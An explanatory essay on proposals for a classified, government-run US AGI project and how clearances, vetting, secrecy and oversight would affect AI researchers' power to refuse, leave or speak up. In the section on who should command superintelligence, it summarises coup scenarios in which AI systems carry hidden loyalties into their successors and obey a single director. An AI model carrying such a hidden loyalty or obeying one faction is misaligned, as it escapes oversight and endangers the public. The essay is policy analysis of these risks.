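# Proposals for a classified, government-run AGI project and what they would do to the leverage of AI staff

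## What are a cleared AGI project and staff leverage?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A cleared AGI project would build it under government direction, with security-cleared core staff and much of the work classified. Since 2024, a congressional commission and several writers have called for or predicted such a project in the United States. They mostly cite espionage, competition with China, and the question of who should control such a powerful technology.

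The project would also change the position of the people building AGI. AI researchers at private companies can refuse a task, quit, or complain in public, which gives them some leverage over employers that need them. They might not keep that leverage if their work required a security clearance.

### Who builds frontier models

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, count OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the leading ones. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) ranked the United States first for hosting top labs and producing frontier models, so a US project could plausibly bring in most of the field.

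It is hard to say how many people can build a frontier model, but a few thousand is a reasonable guess. Company headcounts are a poor guide because they include people in other jobs. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, but many of them sell the product or help customers use it. Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up only 7% of OpenAI's open roles and 12% of Anthropic's in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 28% and 31%. Open roles reflect whom a company wants to hire and are weak evidence of whom it already employs, so multiplying 4,500 by 7% would not give a count of researchers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, also warns that staff figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come out sporadically and are hard to verify.

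Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that "many thousands of people" could make key discoveries in superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans), as Ma (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts a government AGI project in Situational Awareness' *The Project*, a 2024 essay, and expects its core team to be a few hundred people. The two estimates are compatible, since Altman was counting people who could do the work and Aschenbrenner was counting those at the centre of the project. The core researchers would have less leverage if thousands of others could replace them than if nobody could.

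### How a clearance works

A security clearance is the government's finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) distinguishes three levels by the harm a leak would do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Two other categories, usually at the Top Secret level, have stricter rules for access. Sensitive compartmented information covers intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs cover highly sensitive projects. An AGI project would presumably be a special access program or something close to it.

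A person can't apply for a clearance without a federal agency sponsoring them for a particular job. At a contractor, the employer first decides that an employee needs classified access, then asks the agency it works for, which decides whether to start the process. The applicant submits a form about their past, and investigators check it, sometimes with a polygraph. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95% of these investigations. Federal employees then judge the findings against thirteen guidelines, including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, drug use and outside activities. A problem under one guideline does not automatically disqualify the applicant.

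Generally only US citizens qualify for a clearance. An agency can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for "compelling" reasons, but only if investigators can properly examine the previous ten years of that person's life. These rules would restrict staffing more in AI than in most defence work. The White House report lists bringing in more people trained abroad as one of three broad ways to increase the country's supply of AI talent.

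The wait for a clearance is long, though it may be getting shorter. The Congressional Research Service reports that the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took an average of 172 days in fiscal year 2019, against a goal of 114. More recent figures deserve less weight because they come from a contractor-services firm. USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* gives a current target of 75 days for Top Secret and reports that the backlog of initial investigations fell by 65% between the start of 2025 and January 2026. Agencies can also shorten the wait by granting temporary access before an investigation ends.

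A security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information. To see a particular secret, they must also have a "need to know" it for their work and must first sign a nondisclosure agreement, typically Standard Form 312. The government then monitors clearance holders through "continuous vetting", in which automated record checks alert the investigating agency when something troubling turns up in a holder's background.

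Managers apply the need to know across a whole project through compartmentalization, dividing the work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. Much of the work would happen inside a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a guarded and shielded workplace for highly classified material. Aschenbrenner expects the core AGI team to work in one, under "extreme vetting" and constant monitoring, and with "reduced freedom to leave".

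Security clearances are common. About 4.2 million people held one in October 2019, including more than 1.3 million contractors and others not directly employed by the government. Even so, a lab that took on classified work probably wouldn't clear everyone. The Defense Department has told contractors, in *Frequently Asked Questions about the Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Process*, to keep clearances to an "absolute minimum" based on what the contract needs. Cleared and uncleared researchers might well work near each other, and the uncleared ones could not ask what the others were doing.

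### How far the state might come in

Government involvement comes in degrees, and people who talk about "nationalising AI" often run several of them together.

Regulation is the lightest form of government involvement. The state might, for example, license frontier systems while companies still decide what to build and researchers still work for them without clearances. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would fail in the conditions he expects, where AI systems automate AI research and the situation changes every week.

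Under a defence contract, the state becomes a customer with detailed demands. Aschenbrenner's example is the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing built the B-29 bomber for the military and later used what it had learned from military aircraft in the 707 airliner. Today it sells civil jets freely but can sell stealth fighters only to the government. A joint venture goes further, with the labs, the big cloud-computing companies and the government pooling their people and machines in one body. That body keeps private shareholders but works in practice as a national security project. Under outright nationalisation, the state takes over the labs, and researchers might find themselves working for the military. Aschenbrenner accepts that nationalisation could happen but expects a smoother process in which the labs "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks).

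Any of these is a cleared project if the government directs the work, staff need clearances and the work is secret, whoever owns the shares. A nationalised lab whose core work is secret would count, and so would the joint venture. A defence contract counts if the government directs the core research and classifies much of it. Selling a finished model to an agency does not count, though the labs already seek such sales on a small scale. In March 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each advertising ten government sales jobs. Denain and Hutcheson found that one of the OpenAI jobs and two of the Anthropic jobs were aimed at national security.

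Who owns the project may matter less to an individual researcher than it seems. Contractors go through the same clearance procedure as federal employees, so a researcher's working life could change greatly even if they keep the same employer and desk.

### Refusal, exit and voice

Staff leverage is the power of employees to change a decision, and it is greatest when they act together. They can decline a task while keeping the job (refusal), resign (exit), or object inside or outside the organisation (voice). The law sometimes provides a protected channel for voice, which is a way to report wrongdoing or danger where retaliation against the person who reports is illegal.

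The terms exit and voice come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a short 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman on how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). In a later essay, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty held a person back, while voice usually took time, effort and perhaps money. That comparison favours leaving, but he qualified it with cases where the time and effort spent on voice become a benefit and others where exit requires a large sacrifice for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

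Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would make the best critics, tend to leave first. Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a summary of the book, gives two of Hirschman's examples. Customers who might have complained loudest about the Nigerian railways switched to lorries, and the most demanding public-school parents moved their children to private schools. Within limits, loyalty counters this by delaying departure and prompting people to speak.

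If a clearance's secrecy rules made resignation harder, some worried researchers who would otherwise have left might stay and argue. But a manager who knows the critics can't easily leave has less reason to listen to them. Hirschman's scheme alone doesn't settle which effect would be larger.

Refusal does not fit his scheme well, because someone who declines a task has not left and may not have said anything. The political theorist Gene Sharp offers a more useful account in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action, Part 1* (1973). He argued that political power comes from sources in society, and that people can restrict or cut off those sources by withdrawing their cooperation. He listed six: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions (the ability to punish). Brian Martin's review essay, *Gene Sharp's Theory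 of Power*, calls this a consent theory of power, because a ruler would have little power without active support or at least passive acquiescence.

Even punishment requires people to carry it out, and it works only if its targets fear it enough to resume obeying. In a later restatement, *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) included "special personnel" among the people rulers depend on. He wrote that resistance thwarts rulers in proportion to the number of people who disobey, the extent of the institutions that stop cooperating, and how much the rulers depend on them.

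Sharp was writing about whole populations, so his theory may not fully apply to a few hundred well-paid specialists. He wanted noncooperation to be widespread, and he expected rulers to find a loyal section of the people to use against the rest. AI researchers are too few for their noncooperation to be widespread in that sense, so any leverage they have must come from the government's dependence on them. A government that wants AGI and cannot get it without them is very vulnerable if even a small group of them refuses to work, but Sharp's theory gives them very little leverage if the government can do without them.

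### What staff leverage rests on

Four conditions follow fairly directly from the writings of Hirschman and Sharp taken together, though neither of them drew up this list.

1. Staff know what the project is doing.
2. They can find out who agrees with them.
3. They can afford to act.
4. They are hard to replace.

Staff need knowledge before they can use any other leverage, since nobody resigns over a decision they have never heard of. That knowledge also has to be broad enough to judge the decision. Aschenbrenner imagines a project deciding whether to delay its next training run by three months, when its safety measurements have become ambiguous and intelligence has just arrived that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A researcher who sees only the measurements might want to refuse to go on, while one who sees only the intelligence might want to hurry. In a compartmentalized project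 most staff would see one or neither, and a manager could answer any objection by saying, perhaps correctly, that the objector lacks the full picture.

Finding allies matters because, as Sharp put it, people without independent organisation "can be dealt with one by one". In a hypothetical team of 300 researchers, 200 would refuse a task if at least 100 colleagues refused with them. All 200 will refuse if they know this about each other, but none will if each thinks the others are content, even though opinion in the team is the same in both cases. Open letters, group chats and conversations over lunch help people learn where their colleagues stand. Rules about who may discuss what with whom would make this harder, even if nobody wrote them with dissent in mind.

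How freely staff can act depends on what they risk, such as lost pay, a damaged career or perhaps prosecution. Top AI researchers have risked little by quitting, by ordinary standards. Altman called the 2025 market for them the most intense of his career, so someone who left one lab could expect another to want them. A security clearance could add legal and professional risks. Because each person faces these risks individually, they can deter even people who have many allies.

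The evidence is most mixed on how replaceable staff are. *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent*, a Reuters article citing eight sources, describes a competition for researchers based on the belief that a very small number of them can make or break a model. Companies paying millions for individuals presumably believe this, though they may be overpaying. Altman's "many thousands" points the other way. A clearance requirement would at first make staff harder to replace, because it would shrink the pool to people who can pass the vetting, mostly citizens, and a replacement might wait months for full access. Automation could eliminate that advantage. Aschenbrenner supposes in a footnote that by the time superintelligence arrives, AI will have mostly automated the work of lab employees, so whoever controls it would no longer need their cooperation.

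Some kinds of action depend on these conditions more than others. Mass refusal needs all four. A single researcher whom the project could not do without might succeed without allies. Voice depends least on being hard to replace, because the information in a warning can be useful even if the person who gave it loses their job. But that person has to know something worth reporting and be able to reach someone who may lawfully hear it.

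## What do the proposals ask for, and what would they mean for staff?

The best-known proposal is short and doesn't mention staff. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries, published an annual report with 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. According to *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, this recommendation made every AI policy researcher's phone "light up simultaneously", while little else in the report stood out.

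The commission asked for two specific measures. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding, to sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. According to eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, the Secretary of Defense would also give AI projects a "DX Rating". This is the top level in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which determines whose orders suppliers fill first. The rating mainly gets a buyer's orders filled sooner, although MeriTalk, which covers government technology, describes it as a way to get top funding and resources. With it, the project might get chips and generators before other customers, but it wouldn't get researchers, because the rating applies to orders and not to people's jobs.

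The recommendation doesn't cover clearances, where people would work, or whether they could quit. "Manhattan Project-like" might suggest secrecy, though the commission may only have meant speed and money. At a hearing on the report, Commissioner Michael Kuiken called being the "first mover" on AGI critical, according to The Washington Times (2024). The contracting authority is a better clue to what would happen to staff. If the government pays companies to build AGI, the researchers would probably stay on company payrolls, and each contract would determine who needs a clearance. Congress could vote for the whole programme without debating its effects on staff.

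The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, used the same analogy in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. The memorandum urged "moonshot" programmes modelled on past efforts like the Manhattan Project, with short- and long-term strategy teams to support them.

### What Aschenbrenner predicts and what he wants

Aschenbrenner wrote about staff several months before the commission published its report, and in more detail. The main claim of his essay in Situational Awareness, which he calls descriptive, is that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone likes the idea. He expects frightening demonstrations of AI and the discovery that Chinese spies have got into American labs to push Washington to act. The labs would then merge, in a process he compares to the "voluntary" safety commitments they made to the White House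 in 2023.

He also thinks the project is the only sane option, and that if it is coming anyway, the government should start early to give itself a couple of years to fix security and build a working merged lab. He wants to include Britain and other allies, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. None of these preferences depends on his dates being right, and someone who rejects his forecast could still want the Senate to confirm whoever runs such a project.

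Aschenbrenner words the restrictions on staff, such as constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave, as a prediction, writing that adequate security "will involve" them. He is in effect recommending them too, because he thinks the United States might as well give up on AGI if it can't secure the work.

His picture of life inside the project is fairly cheerful. Researchers "get the call", serve out of duty, put up with worse amenities, and gossip about AGI at weekends as they already do in San Francisco. He doesn't discuss researchers who decline the call, or who accept and later change their minds.

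### Who would direct the work and employ the researchers

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the government is in charge, whoever formally employs the staff. He notes that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. By that standard, he considers his main version of the project "unprecedentedly privatized". He defers the details of the arrangement.

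Harris and Harris (2025) tried to work out more of those details in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the AI security company Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and lab researchers, and published the partly redacted report in April 2025. They say they don't want to dwell on whether the government should nationalise the labs, put them on contract or only offer incentives, but they later lean towards a public-private partnership in which the labs supply the technical expertise. If a single department oversees the project, they think it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, security and nonproliferation.

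Harris and Harris would limit the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the chain of command, because most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they spoke to, some of them in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Researchers would presumably remain lab employees.

The proposed funding plan could affect AI staff. Private investors would keep paying for improvements in AI capabilities and would earn returns from any models the project could sell securely. The government would pay directly for security, oversight and work on AI control, which is the study of how to keep a very capable system from acting against its operators' wishes. A control researcher might then depend on Congress for funding, while a colleague working on capabilities depended on investors. That could protect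 the control researcher from commercial pressure, but it would not protect them from a government that wanted to go faster.

Some researchers may welcome a government takeover. Harris and Harris report that a researcher quietly took Jeremie Harris aside during a lab tour and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier AI research. They say others were already calling for it. A few anecdotes don't show what most staff think, but they suggest that a takeover wouldn't simply pit researchers against officials.

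Two other proposals would leave the companies in charge. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary. Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated, require transparency and safety evaluations for a middle tier, and put only high-risk models under something close to military-grade governance. The government would treat the extra security as a joint investment with the labs.

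In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation, compare four ways to improve lab security, ranging from standards with legal force to voluntary cooperation. The voluntary option includes government vetting of lab staff. Neither this option nor Arnold's plan is a full cleared project, because the government wouldn't direct the research. But both could subject researchers to clearances and background checks long before Congress funds any national project.

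*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a much more centralised arrangement, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. It treats this as something that might happen, and offers four priorities and seven safety features to make it less dangerous.

### Who would need vetting

The proposals differ a lot in how many people they would vet. Aschenbrenner's restrictions apply mainly to the core research team. Arnold would require "federal vetting and clearance" for people working on high-risk models. Harris and Harris would require clearance for everyone who works on the project.

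Harris and Harris are also the most specific about what vetting would involve. Investigators would ask where a researcher's relatives live, take a detailed travel history and check the answers against other sources. The project would then continuously monitor staff and their communications and watch "employee atmospherics and trends". It might also have staff hand over personal phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris call some of this privacy-violating and expect it to slow research and frustrate researchers. They argue that any government-backed project expected to produce weapons of mass destruction would use the same basic procedures.

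It isn't clear what employee atmospherics are, but presumably they include morale. Monitoring of that kind might detect a spy, but it would also detect when a team had become unhappy about a safety decision. Researchers who wanted to know how many colleagues shared a worry would have to ask over channels the project could read.

The vetting would fall most heavily on people with ties to China. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high portion of lab employees were Chinese nationals. These are rough estimates from one anonymous person. Intelligence professionals also told them that the Chinese state pressures researchers, including some US citizens of Chinese origin, through their families. The pressure starts with limits on relatives' healthcare or careers and escalates to confiscation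 and imprisonment. If they are right, even a US citizen could fail vetting because of what a foreign government might do to their parents.

To keep foreign talent, Harris and Harris suggest expanding the Limited Access Authorization programme, the existing exception for non-citizens with special expertise. They also want a faster alternative to the ordinary clearance process, which they say ignores much of the public and commercial data about a person. Private firms would do the background checks and the government would certify the results, probably under an executive order.

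The order would also let labs hire and dismiss people on the basis of these checks, so that the labs could avoid wrongful termination lawsuits. This may be the most important proposal in the report for staff leverage. A dismissed researcher could normally threaten to sue. Without that threat, a manager who wanted to remove a persistent critic might be able to cite a borderline background check as the reason, and the chapter on personnel doesn't mention an appeal. The authors recognise that the project will have to decide what to do with researchers who don't pass. They write that executive authorities and other tools can help, but the details are redacted in the public version.

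Arnold would base the high-risk threshold on a model's abilities, such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, and on whether it preserves its goals when someone tries to interfere with them. A task force of lab executives, independent computer scientists and national security officials would set the threshold. A researcher could therefore join an ordinary project and need a clearance a year later because the model had improved. Arnold would add continuous security training and insider-threat programmes, but he doesn't discuss what happens to someone already on the team who can't get cleared or doesn't want to.

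Mitch and colleagues offer three milder forms of vetting.

- The government could extend full clearances to researchers in sensitive roles even if their work isn't tied to a federal contract. They would go through the usual investigation and continuous vetting, and the usual citizenship rule would apply.
- The government could run parts of the same investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. It would pass the findings to the lab, which would decide on employment or access. This might work for foreign nationals, but it would need new legal authority.
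- Labs could submit names for screening against security databases and receive a simple pass or fail.

Other industries have already used name screening like this. Mitch and colleagues report that a former programme for chemical facilities identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access. They also warn that old or incomplete records could lead to innocent people being flagged, and that checks aimed at spies and terrorists might miss someone who is careless or short of money. Clearances could shrink the pool of researchers and add to an existing backlog of investigations. California employment law would also limit some kinds of screening.

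Some of the pressure for clearances comes from inside the labs. Mitch and colleagues note that Anthropic has asked for faster clearances for AI professionals, so that companies and intelligence agencies can exchange information about threats. This would be a modest change if it covered a few people on a security team. But it would still create a small group inside the company who had to handle classified information in a secure room (a SCIF) and could share what they learned with few of their colleagues.

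*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, comes closest to showing what clearances might do to a particular workforce. It presents a fictional scenario as a "best guess" about the arrival of superhuman AI, drawing on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. In the story, staff at a leading lab come to need clearances, and some lose their place. A scenario can't establish that this would happen or how many people it would affect, but it usefully illustrates that a clearance requirement changes who does the work as well as what they may say.

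Under the real clearance rules, non-citizens would be the most obvious people to lose their place. It is harder to say whether critics would too. None of the thirteen guidelines for judging clearances concerns a person's opinions about AI safety, so an investigator would have no obvious reason to reject someone for being worried about it. But an employer normally decides which staff need classified access before any investigation begins, so a lab could keep its critics out of the project by not nominating them, without any official finding against them.

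### Whether staff could leave

Only Aschenbrenner's proposal explicitly considers restricting departures, and only in the phrase "reduced freedom to leave." This might mean that researchers would need permission to travel, couldn't join a competitor for some years, or couldn't quit at all. The last seems unlikely in a project made up of private companies, since American employers generally can't force people to keep working for them. A ban on joining competitors seems much more plausible to me, though he doesn't say which he means.

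The reason for limiting departures is that a project can lock up a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), but it can't erase what people know when they resign. Researchers told Harris and Harris that an expert could pass on some valuable algorithmic insights in a ten-minute conversation, and that a single such insight might let a rival train models ten times more efficiently. Managers will worry more about people leaving when more of the project's advantage consists of ideas.

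China may offer an example of such limits. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made certain employees hand in their passports to stop them from traveling abroad. Local governments reportedly called headhunters who tried to recruit DeepSeek staff and told them to stop. Harris and Harris use these reports as evidence that China is making superintelligence a national priority. They don't suggest copying the measures, and their chapter on personnel includes no limit on resignation.

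Their plan could still make leaving harder in practice. They want new research facilities far from cities, where foreign agents would find it harder to eavesdrop with equipment such as laser microphones. People who quit a San Francisco lab can often find another AI job without moving house, but staff who had moved their families to a remote site would have to move them again, and might have lost touch with other employers in the meantime.

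Harris and Harris accept that some researchers won't want to relocate and live under close surveillance. They suspect that many of the best will come anyway, because these people regard superintelligence as a calling and don't want to be left behind. That is a reasonable guess, but if it's wrong, researchers would have considerable leverage just before the move, when the project needs them and they can still refuse without breaking any secrecy agreement.

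Arnold proposes a new classification system that would treat high-risk models, and the methods used to build them, as state secrets. He doesn't discuss resignation, but knowledge of those methods is much of what makes a researcher attractive to another lab. Researchers who resigned under such a system might be unable to lawfully use a good part of their expertise in their next job. How much they could use would depend on how broadly officials defined the secret methods and whether the new employer had access to the same secrets.

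The RAND vetting option leaves people free to resign, but a failed check might count against them at other labs. If every lab screened names against the same databases, someone wrongly flagged at one would probably be flagged at the others. Staff who knew this might become more cautious even if they had nothing to hide.

### Who would oversee the project

The commission's recommendation gives Congress the power to fund the programme and the executive branch the power to sign contracts, and it creates no special overseer. Congress could withhold money later, but its members would need to know enough about the work to decide when to do so.

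Aschenbrenner is more concerned about this because Congress, and even the Vice President, didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He wants Congress involved because the project would cost trillions and need checks and balances. Beyond Senate confirmation, he mostly relies on the institutions that already restrain the military, including courts, laws and the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. He counts refusal by generals as a safeguard but doesn't ask whether refusal by researchers could be one. A researcher who thinks a training run is too dangerous may have no law to point to, whereas a general can at least appeal to an established idea of an illegal order.

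Harris and Harris offer the most for staff who want to speak up. They would put checks in place before the project needs them and make it possible to halt development after a serious security breach, or if evidence suggested people couldn't control a superintelligence. The overseers would talk to technical researchers "directly and constantly", without going through managers. A full-time technical expert on AI control would report to the project's leadership and have some authority over development and deployment. Researchers would have whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems.

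That could be better than what some staff have now. Harris and Harris say that many technical researchers want to share concerns with the government but their labs don't allow it, and that some labs use policy teams to filter what officials hear. In the project they propose, researchers who disagreed with their bosses would have a recognised way to bypass them. The duty to report would also help, since someone who raised a problem could say they were only following the rules.

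But the protections mostly cover warnings to people inside the project or the government. Harris and Harris also say that the project will have to restrict access to information about major decisions to prevent leaks. A researcher could be safe from retaliation after telling the leadership that a system looked deceptive, and the leadership could still carry on. Their proposals don't settle what the researcher could do next, or what happens when whistleblower protection conflicts with the power to dismiss people over background checks. If a lab fired someone a month after they filed a warning, and cited a problem with their foreign contacts, somebody independent would have to see the files on both to know whether the warning or the contacts were the real reason.

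Arnold's plan includes government audits of data centres but no reporting channel for staff. The omission is a little surprising, since he has written books on whistleblowers and on government secrecy, and says in the article that he deeply values transparency. He argues, correctly, that transparency can't stop espionage, but staff may need protection for reasons unrelated to espionage.

Under the voluntary RAND option, a federal agency would run the background checks and the lab would otherwise govern itself. Mitch and colleagues list whistleblower reporting and protections in the strictest of their four approaches, but not in the two intermediate ones, which rely on federal purchasing rules and industry certification. In the strictest approach, a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce security standards under an act of Congress. A government that adopted only the vetting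 option would therefore add scrutiny of staff without the protections that Mitch and colleagues attach to their mandatory standards.

### The proposals side by side

The table leaves out *AI 2027* because it is a scenario and makes no recommendations. "Not addressed" means that the recommendation or article itself doesn't cover the point, so a government that adopted it would still have to decide.

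| Proposal | Who directs the work | Who employs the researchers | Who must be cleared | May staff leave? | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's first recommendation | Executive branch, through contracts | Not addressed; probably companies | Not addressed | Not addressed | Congress through funding; no special overseer |
| Situational Awareness | Government | Probably a joint venture or merged labs; possibly the military | Core team of a few hundred, under "extreme vetting" | "Reduced freedom to leave", undefined | Congress and existing institutions; Senate confirms key officials |
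| Harris and Harris | Labs day to day, under high-level government supervision | Presumably the labs | Everyone on the project, possibly through certified private checks | No limit in the personnel chapter; labs may dismiss people over background checks | Probably the Energy Department, with direct access to researchers and whistleblower protections |
| Arnold | Companies, under government security rules | Companies | Personnel on high-risk models | Not addressed | Government audits; a task force sets risk thresholds |
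| Mitch and colleagues, vetting option | Companies | Companies | Selected staff in sensitive roles; some options need no clearance | No limit proposed | A federal agency for the checks; otherwise the company |

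## Do the arguments for a government-run project hold up?

Supporters of a government-run project mostly rely on four arguments: only the state can keep AGI from foreign spies, elected officials should control something so powerful, a single project could take the time to be careful, and the United States has to beat China. Aschenbrenner makes all four in Situational Awareness. Each argument could fail on its own, and some justify only measures that fall well short of a project whose staff need security clearances.

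Whether the government should direct the work is a separate question from whether there should be only one project. A government could direct three labs separately, and a single private lab could win the market without government direction. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is mainly about the number of projects, though it predicts that a single one would have especially close ties to the government.

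Forethought isn't convinced that a government-run project is inevitable, though Aschenbrenner might reply that it is and that its merits therefore hardly matter. Rising costs will push some developers out, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs. A government that wants to be heavily involved for security reasons can also work with several companies through contracts and partnerships.

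### Espionage

1. A hostile state would badly want to steal an AGI's weights and the methods behind them.
2. A private lab can't stop a determined state from stealing them.
3. The US government could, if it controlled the people and the buildings.
4. So the government should run the project.

The second premise is plausible. Aschenbrenner doubts that the labs, on their 2024 course, could keep superintelligence even from North Korea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that a spy can get into most companies' AI projects with a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. (Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.) Lab security may have improved since then, but few companies of any kind try to keep out a major intelligence service.

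The conclusion doesn't follow from the third premise, because a government can protect a lab without running it. Forethought suggests that the US government could provide strong security to several projects, or require it and let companies decide how to comply. Companies would have a huge financial incentive to meet the standard if they couldn't build AGI otherwise. Even Aschenbrenner describes what the labs need as "extensive cooperation" from the intelligence community, plus infrastructure such as physical protection for data centres, all of which the government could provide without directing the labs' research.

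A defender could answer that security and research constantly conflict. Someone has to decide who may read the code, or whether to stop work for a month while a team moves to a safer building, and a company's managers will be tempted to choose speed. That's a good reason to let an outside authority overrule managers on security, but a weaker reason to put the same authority in charge of the research, since officials who badly wanted AGI would face the same temptation.

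A single project would also have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. Forethought accepts that this would make it more secure, other things being equal. But a merged project would be a more attractive target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of people and buildings, so a big enough project could have more of them than several small ones. Forethought guesses that centralising would make the weights harder to steal but also make China keener to steal them. If so, centralising would do more to keep AGI from terrorists and small states than from China, the country that worries supporters most.

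People would remain a security risk under any arrangement. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, list human error, ideology, bribery and extortion, and note that even the wartime bomb project leaked to the Soviet Union. They also warn that intense surveillance and air-gapping (keeping computers off outside networks) could put off the best researchers. Vetting staff helps whether they work for the government or a company, so the espionage argument supports clearances better than it supports government direction. Requiring clearances for all of a company's staff might satisfy the argument completely, even if the company's managers still chose the research.

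### Who should command a decisive weapon

1. Superintelligence would, at least at first, be the most powerful military weapon in the world.
2. Democratic governments should control weapons of that kind.
3. If private labs build it, their chief executives will control it.
4. So the government should take charge before it exists.

Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He adds that the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test, presumably meaning OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The checks on government, such as courts, elections and the armed forces' respect for the law, have survived much longer. He sees no reason to treat superintelligence differently from nuclear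 weapons, which the United States doesn't keep in check by letting private companies have their own arsenals.

The second premise is hard to dispute. But "the government" could in practice mean a president and a handful of officials, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways a group that small might use AI to seize power.

- Leaders could replace soldiers or civil servants with AI systems that openly obey them.
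- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into AI systems, which would then pass it on when they helped design their successors.
- A few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack the military.

The three can combine. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the government centralises AI development in "Project Prometheus". The director replaces the researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and has them build secret loyalty to him into every later system. The military eventually deploys drones and tanks that will follow his orders. In another scenario, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers never settle whether the robots should follow his orders or the law when the two conflict. These scenarios illustrate a mechanism but aren't evidence of how likely it is.

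A single project would make all this easier. Forethought points out that outsiders would know much less than the project about how to hide a loyalty, and so about how to find one. No rival would have comparable systems to monitor the project's. The armed forces would depend on one supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect every system they used. Forethought adds in an earlier note that there is only one President, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each can be tied to the White House.

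Aschenbrenner's faith in existing institutions is the weakest part of his case. Those institutions have worked partly because a president who wanted to break the law needed thousands of people to help, and some of them would refuse. AI systems that follow orders would remove much of that protection. The historical record comes from governments staffed by people, so it is much weaker evidence about governments that could do without them.

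Still, the coup argument doesn't favour leaving executives in unsupervised control of superintelligence. Forethought counts them among the likeliest plotters, even in a world with several similar companies. If centralisation does happen, Forethought would prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation. It wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, several companies to sell access to its systems, and no single official to have too much power within it. In an earlier note, Forethought was rather pessimistic about such rules, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A project with enough power might ignore them.

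Mainly because of this risk, Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance, though the authors are very uncertain and list several ways they could be wrong. For example, they may underestimate the danger of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend). They put the chance that it causes a catastrophe below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. A reader who puts it at 50% and thinks a single project would reduce it a lot could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship.

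The public can control how a weapon is used without controlling the laboratory that develops it. Forethought recommends contracts that let either the company or the government veto especially dangerous projects or deployments, which would prevent an executive or a president from acting alone.

### The freedom to slow down

The safety argument starts from the idea that developers will need time at some point, probably between human-level AI and superintelligence, to make sure they can control what they are building.

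1. Competing labs can't take that time, because whoever stops will lose ground.
2. A single national project would have no domestic rival.
3. So a single project could stop when it needed to, and competing labs couldn't.

Aschenbrenner talks about using some of the country's lead to work on safety. Suppose the best American lab is two months ahead of the next one and a year ahead of anyone in China. If it pauses for three months, it falls behind its American competitor. If the two labs merged, they could pause for most of a year and still be ahead of China.

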